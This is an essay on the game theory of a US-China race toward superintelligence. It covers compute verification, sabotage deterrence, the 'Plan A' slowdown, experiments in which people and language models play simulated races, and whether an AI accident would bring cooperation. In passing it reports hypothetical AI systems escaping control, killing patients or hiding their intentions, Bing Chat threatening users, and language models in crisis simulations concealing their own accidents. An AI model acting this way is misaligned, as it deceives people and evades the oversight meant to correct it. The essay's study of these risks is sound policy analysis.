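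Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could gain by committing to reveal internal progress. An outside evaluator, such as the testing organisation METR, could work inside a company and report on its models before release.

More openness does not always help, however. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, July 2026) models firms that can stop but cannot restart. A firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay. If news travels very slowly, racing for ever becomes an equilibrium, and it makes disaster certain. If news travels quickly, every equilibrium ends in a stop, but each firm prefers to stop second.

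In the next version of the model, each firm suspects that its rival may be a "crazy type" that will never stop. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If trust is very high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. At levels in between, they may stop at once or never, and better monitoring can do harm. When a firm can quickly confirm that its rival has stopped, waiting for that confirmation has less of a downside, so a firm that would have stopped unconditionally may now wait. If both wait, neither stops. Even faster monitoring makes early stopping possible again. A partial inspection system could therefore leave Washington and Beijing each waiting for the other to stop first.

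### What inspectors could check

Most proposals for checking compliance with an AI agreement start with computing power. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the United Nations' scientific advisers, argues that frontier AI requires it. Inspectors could track the movement of AI chips or require changes to their design.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and divides the job into tracking new chips, watching those in known data centres, and finding hidden ones.

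New chips are the easiest to track because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese firm TSMC makes almost all advanced chips, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a registered data centre. In the worst case, governments could halt production. Thieves might still take chips in transit, and secret factories would become more practical if dangerous AI no longer needed the most advanced chips.

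In a known data centre, inspectors would want to learn what the chips had been doing without seeing a country's code or its models. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six ways to gather evidence:

1. Security features built into the chips could keep logs of their activity.
2. Devices on the cables between chips could record the data they exchange.
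3. Sensors could measure physical signs of activity, such as power use.
4. Whistleblowers could report violations.
5. Inspectors could interview staff.
6. Intelligence agencies could collect their own information.

In the third method, a country would declare which models it trained and what code and data it used. Computers trusted by both sides would repeat parts of the declared work and check whether the results match. Power meters would show roughly how much computing the data centre did in total. If the declared work fell short of that total, some of the chips had been used for something else.

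No single measurement would be enough. A climate simulation or a financial model can use power much as AI training does, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), and nobody has published figures on how often a power-based test would give false alarms. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* says that inspectors could not rely only on totals, such as the number of operations used to train a model. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording evidence at the link between a data centre and the outside world, so that neither side has to trust the other's chips.

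Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every obstacle they identified. But they expect that, until engineers make substantial progress, a determined state could get around the chip-based and sensor-based methods. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start sooner, although their value depends on how loyal a government's staff are. In August 2026, the people doing the technical work were still "a small group of engineers", according to *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026).

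Hidden data centres are the weakest point in each side's ability to watch the other. Koopmanschap and Barten measure a data centre's size in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. A site with the equivalent of 10,000 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on such a small building. In one test, a program that classified satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below it. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a hotel's, and at 100, the whole facility fits in a 12-metre shipping container.

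These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a government were trying, Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out a secret facility with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though one near the upper end would be hard to conceal. Chip records put a rough limit on how many chips could be hidden. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Investigators could probably trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

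Whether a hidden site of that size matters depends on the limit in the agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China that would forbid training runs of more than 10^24 operations. At a typical 400 trillion operations per second per chip, 10,000 hidden H100s could pass that limit in about three days. Other proposals set the limit a thousand times higher, at 10^27, which the same site would need about eight years to reach.

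Better algorithms make verification harder each year, because they let a smaller site do the same work. Inspectors who count chips would not see that improvement, nor would they see AI outside data centres. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons. Baker and colleagues warn that a country could obey a technical rule and still build something dangerous if the rule measured the wrong thing.

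AI has no equivalent of the instruments that detected atmospheric nuclear explosions from abroad. Satellites can find a large data centre, but only access to the site can show what its chips are doing. The Soviet Union refused that kind of access for decades because it feared what inspectors would learn. Verification methods that protect secrets would reduce this fear if both governments trusted the equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how Washington and Beijing would check each other's enforcement. American and Chinese researchers have begun to work on the question together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) draws on past cooperation between the two countries to explore what joint verification could and could not do.

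### Sabotage in place of trust

Some strategists would rely on threats instead of inspectors. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI, proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A state that saw a rival getting close to superintelligence would sabotage the project. It could secretly spoil training runs, launch cyberattacks on the data centres or, as a last resort, bomb them. Since each side would expect this, neither would try to win alone. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* compares the result to the nuclear stalemate that followed the American monopoly on the bomb.

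In game theory terms, the threat lowers T, the payoff for racing while the other side pauses. It adds the penalty that a prisoner's dilemma lacks, and no world authority has to impose it.

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, separates two claims that supporters and critics had treated as one. The first is a prediction that China will act to avoid being disempowered and the United States will back down rather than risk a world war, so the United States will not build superintelligence alone. The second is a recommendation that people try to make this standoff stable so that the two countries can advance slowly together. Following that recommendation could be reckless even if the prediction is right.

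Deterrence requires each government to know when the other is getting close, because it loses if it reacts too late and starts a needless conflict if it reacts too early. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang therefore wanted agreed steps of escalation and data centres that were more transparent and far from cities. A state that can sabotage its rival's projects doesn't have to trust the rival's promises, but it still has to know what the rival is doing, so the delays that weaken a pacing agreement would weaken deterrence too.

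Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider deterrence a promising alternative to racing because it slows both sides, but they think it could become unstable. If companies learned to protect their data centres against spies and hackers, missiles would be the only way left to stop a rival. A government would then have to choose between accepting defeat and attacking a nuclear power. Katzke and Futerman had already used this danger to argue against racing at all.

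RAND researchers have examined the scheme in several papers. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) assesses it as a form of preventive sabotage modelled on nuclear deterrence. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by Mazarr, proposes mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Resilience would help by making a rival's lead less frightening, which reduces the benefit of winning.

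*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) includes sabotage in a formal model of the United States and China. In the model's simplest version, a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, economic growth is highest when the two countries cooperate, but in equilibrium each sabotages the other. Sabotage here is a way of competing that leaves both countries worse off. MAIM's supporters expect the threat of sabotage to be enough of a deterrent, whereas in Root's equilibrium both countries carry it out.

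Root then adds repeated play, the possibility of a first strike, and "wonder weapons" that a breakthrough in AGI might produce, and finds that each makes the rivalry worse. Abraham and colleagues, also at RAND, found that repeated play could support restraint. Both results can be true, because the threat of later punishment doesn't deter a country that expects to win before the punishment arrives. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root includes dangers that build up for both countries, such as misuse or loss of control.

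### Plan A

The most detailed plan for a US-China slowdown uses both inspection and the threat of destruction. *AI 2040*, published in 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describes a scenario in which a deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls it Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction.

Each government would regulate its own companies, and both would be able to see what the other's companies were doing. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview with *AI 2027* co-author Daniel Kokotajlo, describes an arrangement in which developers would publish the designs and training methods used in frontier data centres. Several companies in several countries would reach similar levels, so that nobody had an overwhelming lead. In their summary of the interview, Rodriguez and Cox report that about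 99 per cent of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare. The first monitoring equipment would cost less than 10 billion dollars.

The deal would slow improvements in software but let computing power grow. More computing power would allow developers to use safer but less efficient methods. Because it would also speed up a renewed race if the deal collapsed, the plan makes the new data centres easy to destroy. The United States would build its share in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its share in Canada, next to the United States. Neither country could defend its sites, but each could wreck them as it left. Both would then rely on smaller stocks of chips, agreed in advance.

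*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a post by one of the plan's authors, gives unusually frank estimates of how it could fail:

- The deal has about a 50 per cent chance of breaking down or seriously decaying within ten years.
- A competent secret Chinese project could divert about 0.5 per cent of the world's computing power, and an American one probably a similar share.
- There is about a 20 per cent risk that a secret project overtakes the deal or comes close enough to force the others' hand.

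The author estimates a 95 per cent chance of a great future if the world carries out the plan well for ten years, and a 20 per cent chance with no slowdown. If a broken deal were no better than none, a 50 per cent chance of breakdown would lower the 95 per cent to about 58 per cent. These are personal judgements, but if they are right, the plan is worth trying even though it may well fail.

Critics question whether a broken deal would be no worse than no deal. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* points out that the world's computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If the deal then collapsed before anybody destroyed the data centres, AI could improve far faster than it would have without a deal. The growth also makes cheating more dangerous, because 0.5 per cent of the world's computing power in 2040 would equal half of the 2033 total.

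Publishing research also has a drawback, because secret projects can use it. The post estimates that they could use 38 per cent of all progress if developers published everything, against 7 per cent under the strictest secrecy. In a comment on the announcement of *AI 2040*, one reader objected that open research might lead somebody to an algorithm that needs no giant data centre, and then controlling chips would not help. Another replied that most progress in algorithms depends on large amounts of computing. The dispute matters for every agreement based on controlling chips, including the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which would also restrict dangerous research.

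Even perfect inspection would not settle which country leads. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that Plan A attracts China by offering access to algorithms, time to catch up and a place near the frontier, and that these are the terms Washington is least likely to accept. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader lets its rival catch up when the danger is great enough to make that in its interest, so an American government would first have to believe the danger is that great. Washington would more readily accept a deal that preserved a decisive American lead, but Friedman expects Beijing to see such a deal as containment.

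## How people and language models behave in simulated AI races

Game theory describes what rational players would do, but real leaders may choose differently. Researchers can't experiment on the American and Chinese governments, so they have watched paid volunteers, language models and former officials play simplified AI races.

### A race between strangers

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The 340 who finished averaged about 28 years old, and 44 per cent were South African. The Future of Life Institute helped fund the work.

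The experiment grew out of evolutionary models that Han and colleagues had published since 2020, in which developers in a large population copy whichever strategy earns more. Those models predicted when unsafe development would spread and how rules and incentives could limit it, but there was little evidence of how people would behave in such a race.

Each participant played a company racing against one other participant, under these rules:

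1. In every round, both players choose at the same moment between safe development, which moves a company forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moves it 1.5 steps.
2. A round pays each player 1 point if both choose safe and 2 points if both choose unsafe. If only one chooses unsafe, that player gets 2.4 and the other gets 0.6.
3. After the fifth round and every later one, there is a 20 per cent chance that the race ends. The average race lasts nine rounds.
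4. The player who is ahead at the end wins 100 points. In a tie, each gets 50.
5. The winner, or each player in a tie, may then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback is the share of that player's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

Players could see each other's previous move, progress and accumulated risk. The 100-point prize was worth £2.

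### How accumulated risk changes the game

A single round has the payoffs of a deadlock game, since both players earn more if they both race than if they both hold back. The risk of a setback changes the total payoffs over the whole race.

Over nine rounds, two players who always choose safe earn 9 points each and split the prize, for a total of 59 each. Two players who always choose unsafe earn 18 points each and split the prize, for a total of 68 each, but each player keeps that total only by avoiding a setback. If p is the maximum risk, players who both always choose unsafe get 68 × (1 − p) points each on average, which is less than 59 when p is above about 13 per cent.

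The same method gives the totals when one player is always safe and the other is always unsafe. The version with a 30 per cent risk shows where the prisoner's dilemma lies, although nobody played it.

| Maximum risk | Both safe (R) | Unsafe alone (T) | Both unsafe (P) | Safe alone (S) | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Deadlock |
| 30% | 59 | 85.1 | 47.6 | 5.4 | Prisoner's dilemma |
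| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 27.2 | 5.4 | Stag hunt |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 5.4 | Stag hunt |

The table assumes that players never switch between safe and unsafe moves. If they can switch, a player can beat a rival who always chooses safe by making a single unsafe move, which is enough to finish half a step ahead. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, that move brings a 10 per cent chance of a setback and raises the player's expected total from 59 to about 99. Always choosing safe is therefore never an equilibrium when players can vary their moves.

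Fernández Domingos and Han also considered players who copy their rival's last move. At 90 per cent risk, starting safe and then copying was the only equilibrium among the strategies they compared. This partly reflects an oddity of the rules, under which a player who starts safe and then copies a reckless rival stays half a step behind, never wins, and so never faces a setback.

### What the players did

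From the second round on, players chose unsafe development 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time when it was 60 or 90 per cent. Raising the risk turned the game from a deadlock into a stag hunt, but reduced unsafe play by only eight percentage points. This is consistent with theory, since mutual racing is also an equilibrium in a stag hunt, but it suggests that greater danger may not produce restraint by itself.

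The evolutionary model predicted a much sharper change. In a reconstruction by Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (*Humans Are More Diverse*, 2026), the model's standard settings gave 99 per cent unsafe play at the lowest risk, 98 per cent at the middle one and 2 per cent at the highest. Fernández Domingos and Han could match the human results only by assuming that players make many random choices and barely favour the strategies that earn more.

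Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that people would play more safely at 90 per cent risk than at 60, and that a player's taste for gambling would affect how safely they played. The results supported neither prediction. The researchers then added the group with a 10 per cent risk and looked for other patterns, so a new experiment is still needed to confirm their main findings.

The clearest pattern was that players tended to match their rival's moves. The odds of an unsafe move were about 2.4 times as high after a rival's unsafe move as after a safe one. A player who chose unsafe half the time after a safe move would therefore choose it about 70 per cent of the time after an unsafe one.

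The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind makes people reckless, is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of an unsafe move by about a quarter, which fits the theoretical claim that laggards take more risk. But this result was barely statistically significant, and after a player's own unsafe move the estimated effect was in the opposite direction. Position had no clear effect in a simpler analysis that didn't let its effect vary with the previous round's moves. The effect of position is also hard to separate from habit, because players get ahead by choosing unsafe.

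### Language models in the same race

In August 2026 Pham, Fernández Domingos, Han and colleagues put language models in the same game. Seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each played both companies in 30 races. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe choices ranged from 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. It was 22 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5, compared with 56 per cent for people.

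The models also responded differently to risk. The table gives the share of unsafe moves at each maximum risk for people and for the five models with published figures.

| Player | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
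| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |

Claude Opus 5 chose the unsafe option almost every time when the risk was lowest and almost never when it was highest. This is close to the best strategy under the payoffs for two players who expect each other to behave alike. GPT-5.4-nano had nearly the same average as people, but individual people varied far more than copies of one model did. Pham and colleagues sorted the races into eleven common patterns of play. People showed all eleven, while Claude Opus 5 showed only two.

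A sentence in the prompt could affect a model's play more than the rules of the game did. Telling a model that its company's executive loved risk rather than avoided it raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. Among people, a taste for gambling was almost unrelated to unsafe play. Adding rivals had no consistent effect on the two models tested this way. GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 16 per cent of the time with three players, 27 per cent with four and 22 per cent with five, but the payoffs also changed with the number of players.

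It is unclear how well the models in the comparison understood the race. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in a small model that was not among them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but correctly updated the state of the race after a move only 22 per cent of the time. A model can therefore produce plausible moves without keeping track of the race.

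### What models advise in dangerous dilemmas

Language models may influence a real race if officials ask them for advice. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests the advice they give in 1,535 short scenarios, each built on a simple two-player game. The scenarios were generated with GPT-5.1 from entries in a catalogue of AI risks. In one, a defence minister must either accept verifiable limits on autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment, while a rival state makes the same choice. Claude Opus 4.5 advised accepting the limits, and Grok 4.1 Fast advised speeding up deployment.

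Across 15 models, 61 per cent of the choices were the best ones for both sides taken together. The results for the two games most often used to describe the AI race varied widely:

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 70% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 26% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% |
| Average of all 15 | 47% | 57% |

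A player that cared only about its own payoff would never cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma but might in a stag hunt. Gemini 3 Flash came close to this pattern. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 cooperated more often in the prisoner's dilemma than in the stag hunt, so something other than the payoffs was guiding their choices.

Much of that guidance came from the story. When Cobben and colleagues removed it and showed only the payoffs, the models chose the selfish option in about 91 per cent of prisoner's dilemmas. Adding the payoffs to the story also made the models less cooperative on average. An official who gave a model a table of payoffs might therefore get more aggressive advice than one who described the same situation in words.

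Cobben and colleagues then told six of the models that some institution would help the two sides. A trusted mediator who privately recommended an action to each side worked best, raising the share of jointly best choices from 62 per cent to 93 per cent. But in games of chicken, the share of head-on collisions rose from 6 per cent to 26 per cent when the two sides exchanged messages, and to 38 per cent when they signed contracts. Many models pressed ahead when told that the other side would give way. These institutions existed only as text in a prompt, and the United States and China would first have to find a mediator they both trusted.

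The benchmark has other limits. Each scenario has two sides with equal roles and a single decision, with no later rounds in which to reward restraint or punish cheating. In the main results, each model played against itself, which makes coordination easier. When different models were paired, the share of jointly best choices was 6 percentage points lower on average. GPT-5.1 wrote and filtered the scenarios, although two human annotators agreed on the type of game in 26 of 30 samples. Results for particular models become outdated quickly, and providers withdrew two of the 15 models before Cobben and colleagues could repeat the tests.

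### Forty-three games of Intelligence Rising

People with relevant experience have simulated AI races in *Intelligence Rising*, a strategy game about the future of AI. Usually, four teams play governments such as the United States and China and companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025). A game takes four to five hours. Unlike the players in the online experiment, the teams can talk, bargain and break promises, and a facilitator decides the consequences of their actions.

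*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024; published in *Futures* in 2025) describes 43 games played between 2020 and 2024. Races recurred across the games and destabilised the simulated world. Teams rarely agreed to slow down, and they often defected.

The study gives frequencies in phrases such as "few games", without counts. The missing counts matter most for understanding what preceded the agreements. Unexpected crises could change a game dramatically, but readers can't tell how often a crisis led teams to cooperate and how often it made them race harder.

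The evidence also comes from the facilitators who ran the games, some of whom designed the game. Their views about AI could have shaped both what happened in a game and what they remembered afterwards. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator ruled that this made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. The players' decision is evidence that experienced people also race in such a game, but the consequence for Taiwan was the moderator's judgement.

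### How governments differ from the players

How people play for a £2 prize is weak evidence of how leaders would make decisions that could kill millions of people. Higher stakes could make leaders more careful, but they would also make defeat more frightening, so it is hard to tell whether the experiment overstates or understates the risks leaders would take. Former officials represent a government better than online volunteers do, but they also lose nothing when a simulated war begins, and a reckless move may make the exercise more interesting for them.

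The players in the online race also knew much more than governments do. They were told the maximum risk as an exact percentage and saw each of their rival's moves as soon as the round ended. American and Chinese leaders have no agreed estimate of the danger, and either side could miss a secret project for months. The habit of answering in kind could then do more damage, because a government might respond to a move its rival never made.

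A setback in the experiment also hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas a loss of control over AI could harm both countries. Each country would then have a reason, which the players lacked, to care about the other's safety work. Even with such a reason, the players could not have talked, signed an agreement or sent inspectors. Their 56 per cent rate of unsafe play therefore does not predict what two governments would do if they could negotiate.

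The tendency to copy a rival's last move is the result most likely to apply more widely, because Fernández Domingos and Han point to the same behaviour in many earlier experiments with repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Players tended to copy their rival's safe choices as well as unsafe ones. A government that wanted to test whether its rival would respond to restraint could begin with a small, easily reversed step that the rival can see.

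## Whether an AI accident would bring cooperation

According to NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell said in February 2026 that the head of a leading AI company had privately told him the best case would be a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, because it would get governments to regulate. In a longer account on a podcast later that year, quoted in Gardels's *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, Russell said the executive expects no effective government action before such a disaster. The alternative, in the executive's view, is that governments never step in and "a much bigger and perhaps irreversible catastrophe" follows.

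The remark is second-hand, and it suits the executive's interests, because anyone who believes that only a disaster can make governments act has an excuse to keep building in the meantime. Russell is more sympathetic, and thinks investors would fire a company head who stopped alone. The remark is also about governments regulating companies, which is easier than reaching an agreement between Washington and Beijing. After Chernobyl, governments agreed within five months to warn each other of accidents, but took eight years to agree on mild safety rules.

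Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks led to modern AI, also expects a disaster of this kind. In November 2026 he warned that it was only a matter of time (Landymore, 2026, *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout" Caused by AI*). About two weeks later, Kennedy reported a similar warning from him (2026, *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*).

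### Warning shots, fire alarms and warning signs

People who expect an accident to change governments' minds usually call it a warning shot. AI Impacts distinguishes this from several terms that writers often confuse with it:

- A warning shot is a global catastrophe that makes people more concerned about future catastrophes, and so reduces existential risk, the danger of human extinction or something equally permanent.
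- A fire alarm creates common knowledge that it is time to act and that acting is socially acceptable. It need not hurt anyone.
- A warning sign is any event that increases concern about an existential risk, whether or not the event is itself a catastrophe.
- A Sputnik moment convinces a country that it must do something, especially because a competitor has a technology that it lacks.

This strict definition of a warning shot would exclude even Chernobyl, because AI Impacts rates the accident's harm as catastrophic only locally. Most people who write about AI use the term more loosely, for any survivable event that makes people take a larger danger seriously.

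Something is common knowledge when everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody else knows it, and so on. People who smell smoke in a crowded room may stay seated because nobody else is moving. If a fire alarm rings, they learn little about the fire that they didn't already suspect, but each of them now knows that the others have heard the alarm too.

### How much an accident should change a government's mind

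Suppose a government thinks superintelligence has a 5 per cent chance of causing doom. It considers doom nine times as bad as winning is good, so it would prefer a mutual pause to racing alone only if that chance were above 10 per cent. Then an AI system escapes control and shuts down a national power grid. Officials judge such an accident three times as likely if superintelligence would cause doom as if it would not.

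Suppose superintelligence would cause doom in 50 of 1,000 possible worlds. If the accident happens in 30 per cent of those 50 dangerous worlds and 10 per cent of the 950 safe ones, it happens in 15 dangerous worlds and 95 safe ones. A government that has seen the accident must be in one of those 110 worlds, so its estimate of the chance of doom should rise from 5 per cent to 15 in 110, or about 14 per cent. The government now prefers a mutual pause to racing alone.

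The result depends heavily on where the government starts.

| Estimate before the accident | Estimate afterwards | How many times likelier the accident must be in dangerous worlds to bring the estimate to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 111 |
| 1% | 2.9% | 11 |
| 2% | 5.8% | 5.4 |
| 5% | 13.6% | 2.1 |

Two governments could therefore see the same accident, reason correctly about it and still disagree about whether to pause. A period without an accident is also evidence, though weaker. In the example, it should lower the government's estimate from 5 per cent to about 3.9.

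### When only one government changes its mind

The next table shows how the update changes the game. Winning safely is worth 1, losing −1, and doom −9, and each country wins half the time if both race.

| Outcome | Chance of doom 5% | Chance of doom 14% |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause (R) | 0 | 0 |
| Race alone (T) | 0.50 | −0.36 |
| Both race (P) | −0.45 | −1.23 |
| Pause alone (S) | −1.40 | −2.09 |

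The first column of payoffs is a prisoner's dilemma and the second is a stag hunt. If the accident moves American leaders' estimate of the risk to 14 per cent and leaves Chinese leaders' estimate at 5 per cent, China still does better by racing whatever the United States does. The United States then races too, because its payoff is −1.23 if it races and −2.09 if it doesn't.

Even if both governments move to 14 per cent, each should pause only if it is at least 70 per cent sure that the other will. If American leaders think there is only a 60 per cent chance that the accident has changed minds in Beijing, they will race, and Chinese leaders may reason the same way about Washington. If both governments regard losing as no better than doom, each needs to be 92 per cent sure that the other will pause.

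Secret intelligence would not be enough to keep the two countries from racing. Suppose American spies learn that Chinese leaders are frightened, but Chinese leaders don't know that the Americans are also frightened. Beijing expects Washington to race, so it races. Washington can predict this, so it races as well. A joint public statement would help more, because each side would know that the other had heard it. But mutual racing is still an equilibrium in a stag hunt, so each government would also have to expect the other to act on the statement.

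A much more frightening accident could make trust unnecessary. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a country that pauses while its rival races can still win safely. In one case, two equal countries are in a winner-takes-all race, with σ, the model's measure of uncertainty about the technology, at 0.1. Both consider a catastrophe as bad as winning is good. At the 15 per cent risk that Roussel and colleagues assume for racing, both race. If the accident raised the countries' estimate of that risk without changing how much speed racing gains, a mutual pause would become stable above about 19 per cent. The estimate would have to exceed about 47 per cent before each country would pause even if its rival raced.

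Roussel and colleagues assume that both countries have the same view of the danger. They suggest that differing beliefs, and how much each country can learn about the other's beliefs, would affect whether a moratorium is rational, but they leave this for future work.

### Why people might not see a warning

Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks too many people in AI safety are counting on an accident to persuade the public for them. She considers it callous to hope for one, and argues that a disaster works as a warning only for people who already know enough about the danger to see what it means.

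In her example, an AI system that runs intensive-care equipment decides that several thousand patients would suffer less if they were dead, and kills them. The news comes out one hospital at a time. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty software update, while a victim's family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the cause, many people have settled on another explanation or lost interest. Others argue about whether doctors should have kept such patients alive.

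In the power-grid example, suppose ordinary faults or foreign hackers cause a similar blackout in a further 20 per cent of both dangerous and safe worlds. Officials who can't tell the causes apart would then see a blackout in 25 of the 50 dangerous worlds and 285 of the 950 safe ones. After a blackout, their estimate of the probability that their world is dangerous would rise only to about 8 per cent, below the 10 per cent they need to prefer a mutual pause.

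One reply to Elmore is that political attention comes in bursts, so campaigners should prepare for them. She agrees, but says somebody has to do the slow work of persuasion first. Another reply is that accidents are useful mainly to engineers, who can study exactly what went wrong, as investigators do after a plane crash. Studying an accident helps if the next system resembles the one that failed and the world can survive the accident.

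If an accident does little harm, people may dismiss it as a bug. The essayist Gwern Branwen points out that people have to infer that an event was a "warning shot", since by definition nothing very bad has happened yet. A system that tries to deceive someone and fails looks incompetent, or even funny. Engineers fix the behaviour, and the public gets used to hearing about such incidents.

The usual example of an AI incident is Microsoft's Bing Chat, an AI search assistant released in February 2023. It sometimes threatened its users but could not harm them. According to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), Microsoft corrected the behaviour but never published a report on its causes. More serious incidents in 2026 caused more alarm, but none was a catastrophe.

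Officials could even find a contained accident reassuring. If they see it as proof that the safeguards work, and think such a result is half as likely in a dangerous world as in a safe one, their estimate of the chance that the world is dangerous should fall from 5 per cent to about 2.6 per cent. They may be right to take some comfort, but success can also hide a weakness. Casper and colleagues mention the space shuttle *Challenger*, which made nine successful flights before it exploded in 1986. Those successes helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings.

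The first serious accident might also be impossible to survive. In the power-grid example, the accident happens in only 15 of the 50 dangerous worlds, so governments in the other 35 never get that warning. A system capable of planning might hide its intentions until it was too strong to stop. Nobody knows how often smaller disasters would come first, so waiting for one is risky even if governments would respond well to it.

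### Blaming the rival

Tan considers three possible warning shots: a trading system that sets off a financial crash while trying to maximise profits, a system that cuts power to hospitals to balance the grid, and terrorists who use a freely available model to design a new disease. He predicts that none would slow a winner-takes-all race unless governments responded by changing the payoffs, for example by sharing the prize. His model leaves out the possibility of a mutual pause but is useful for seeing how blame affects a race.

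In Tan's model, a state compares deploying its own system with letting its rival deploy one. If I is the cost of deployment, D is the cost of a disaster, and π is the chance that a given side's system works safely, the state prefers to go first when the prize is worth more than

(I − D × (own π − rival's π)) / own π

An accident raises D. If the state trusts its own engineers more than its rival's, a higher D means that a smaller prize is enough to make it go first. But an accident can also change how much the state trusts each side's engineers. The table uses I = 1.

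| Situation | D | Own π | Rival's π | Prize above which the state goes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the accident | 2 | 60% | 40% | 1 |
| Accident changes neither side's reputation | 4 | 60% | 40% | 0.33 |
| State blames its rival's methods | 4 | 60% | 20% | None needed |
| State doubts its own methods | 4 | 40% | 40% | 2.5 |

An AI accident can lead a country to develop AI faster if it blames its rival, or more slowly if it blames itself. An accident in the United States or China might therefore convince officials in the other country that they must win the race. Cooperation is most likely if an accident makes both countries doubt their own engineers.

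The two governments blamed each other for COVID-19. In March 2020 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman suggested that the US Army might have brought the virus to Wuhan, and President Trump began calling it the "Chinese virus". AI Impacts found in 2023 that the theory that the virus leaked from a laboratory had led to some efforts to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, but no significant policy change. In May 2025, more than five years after the pandemic began, Trump ordered restrictions on federal funding for such research, a national measure aimed partly at work in China.

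Blame would be more dangerous if one side mistook an accident for an attack. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) simulated nuclear crises between language models, with random accidents that made a move more aggressive than the player had intended. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. Each model was told privately when its own move had gone wrong and was prompted to consider saying so. No model told its opponent, and models read their opponents' accidents as deliberate aggression.

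The players were language models, so their choices are weak evidence of how presidents would act. The models may have stayed silent to keep their opponents guessing, or because they were poor at diplomacy. But human officials would face the same problem, because a blackout caused by an escaped AI could look like a cyberattack, and the government whose system had escaped might not want to admit that it had lost control.

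### A surge of spending, or rules for the wrong danger

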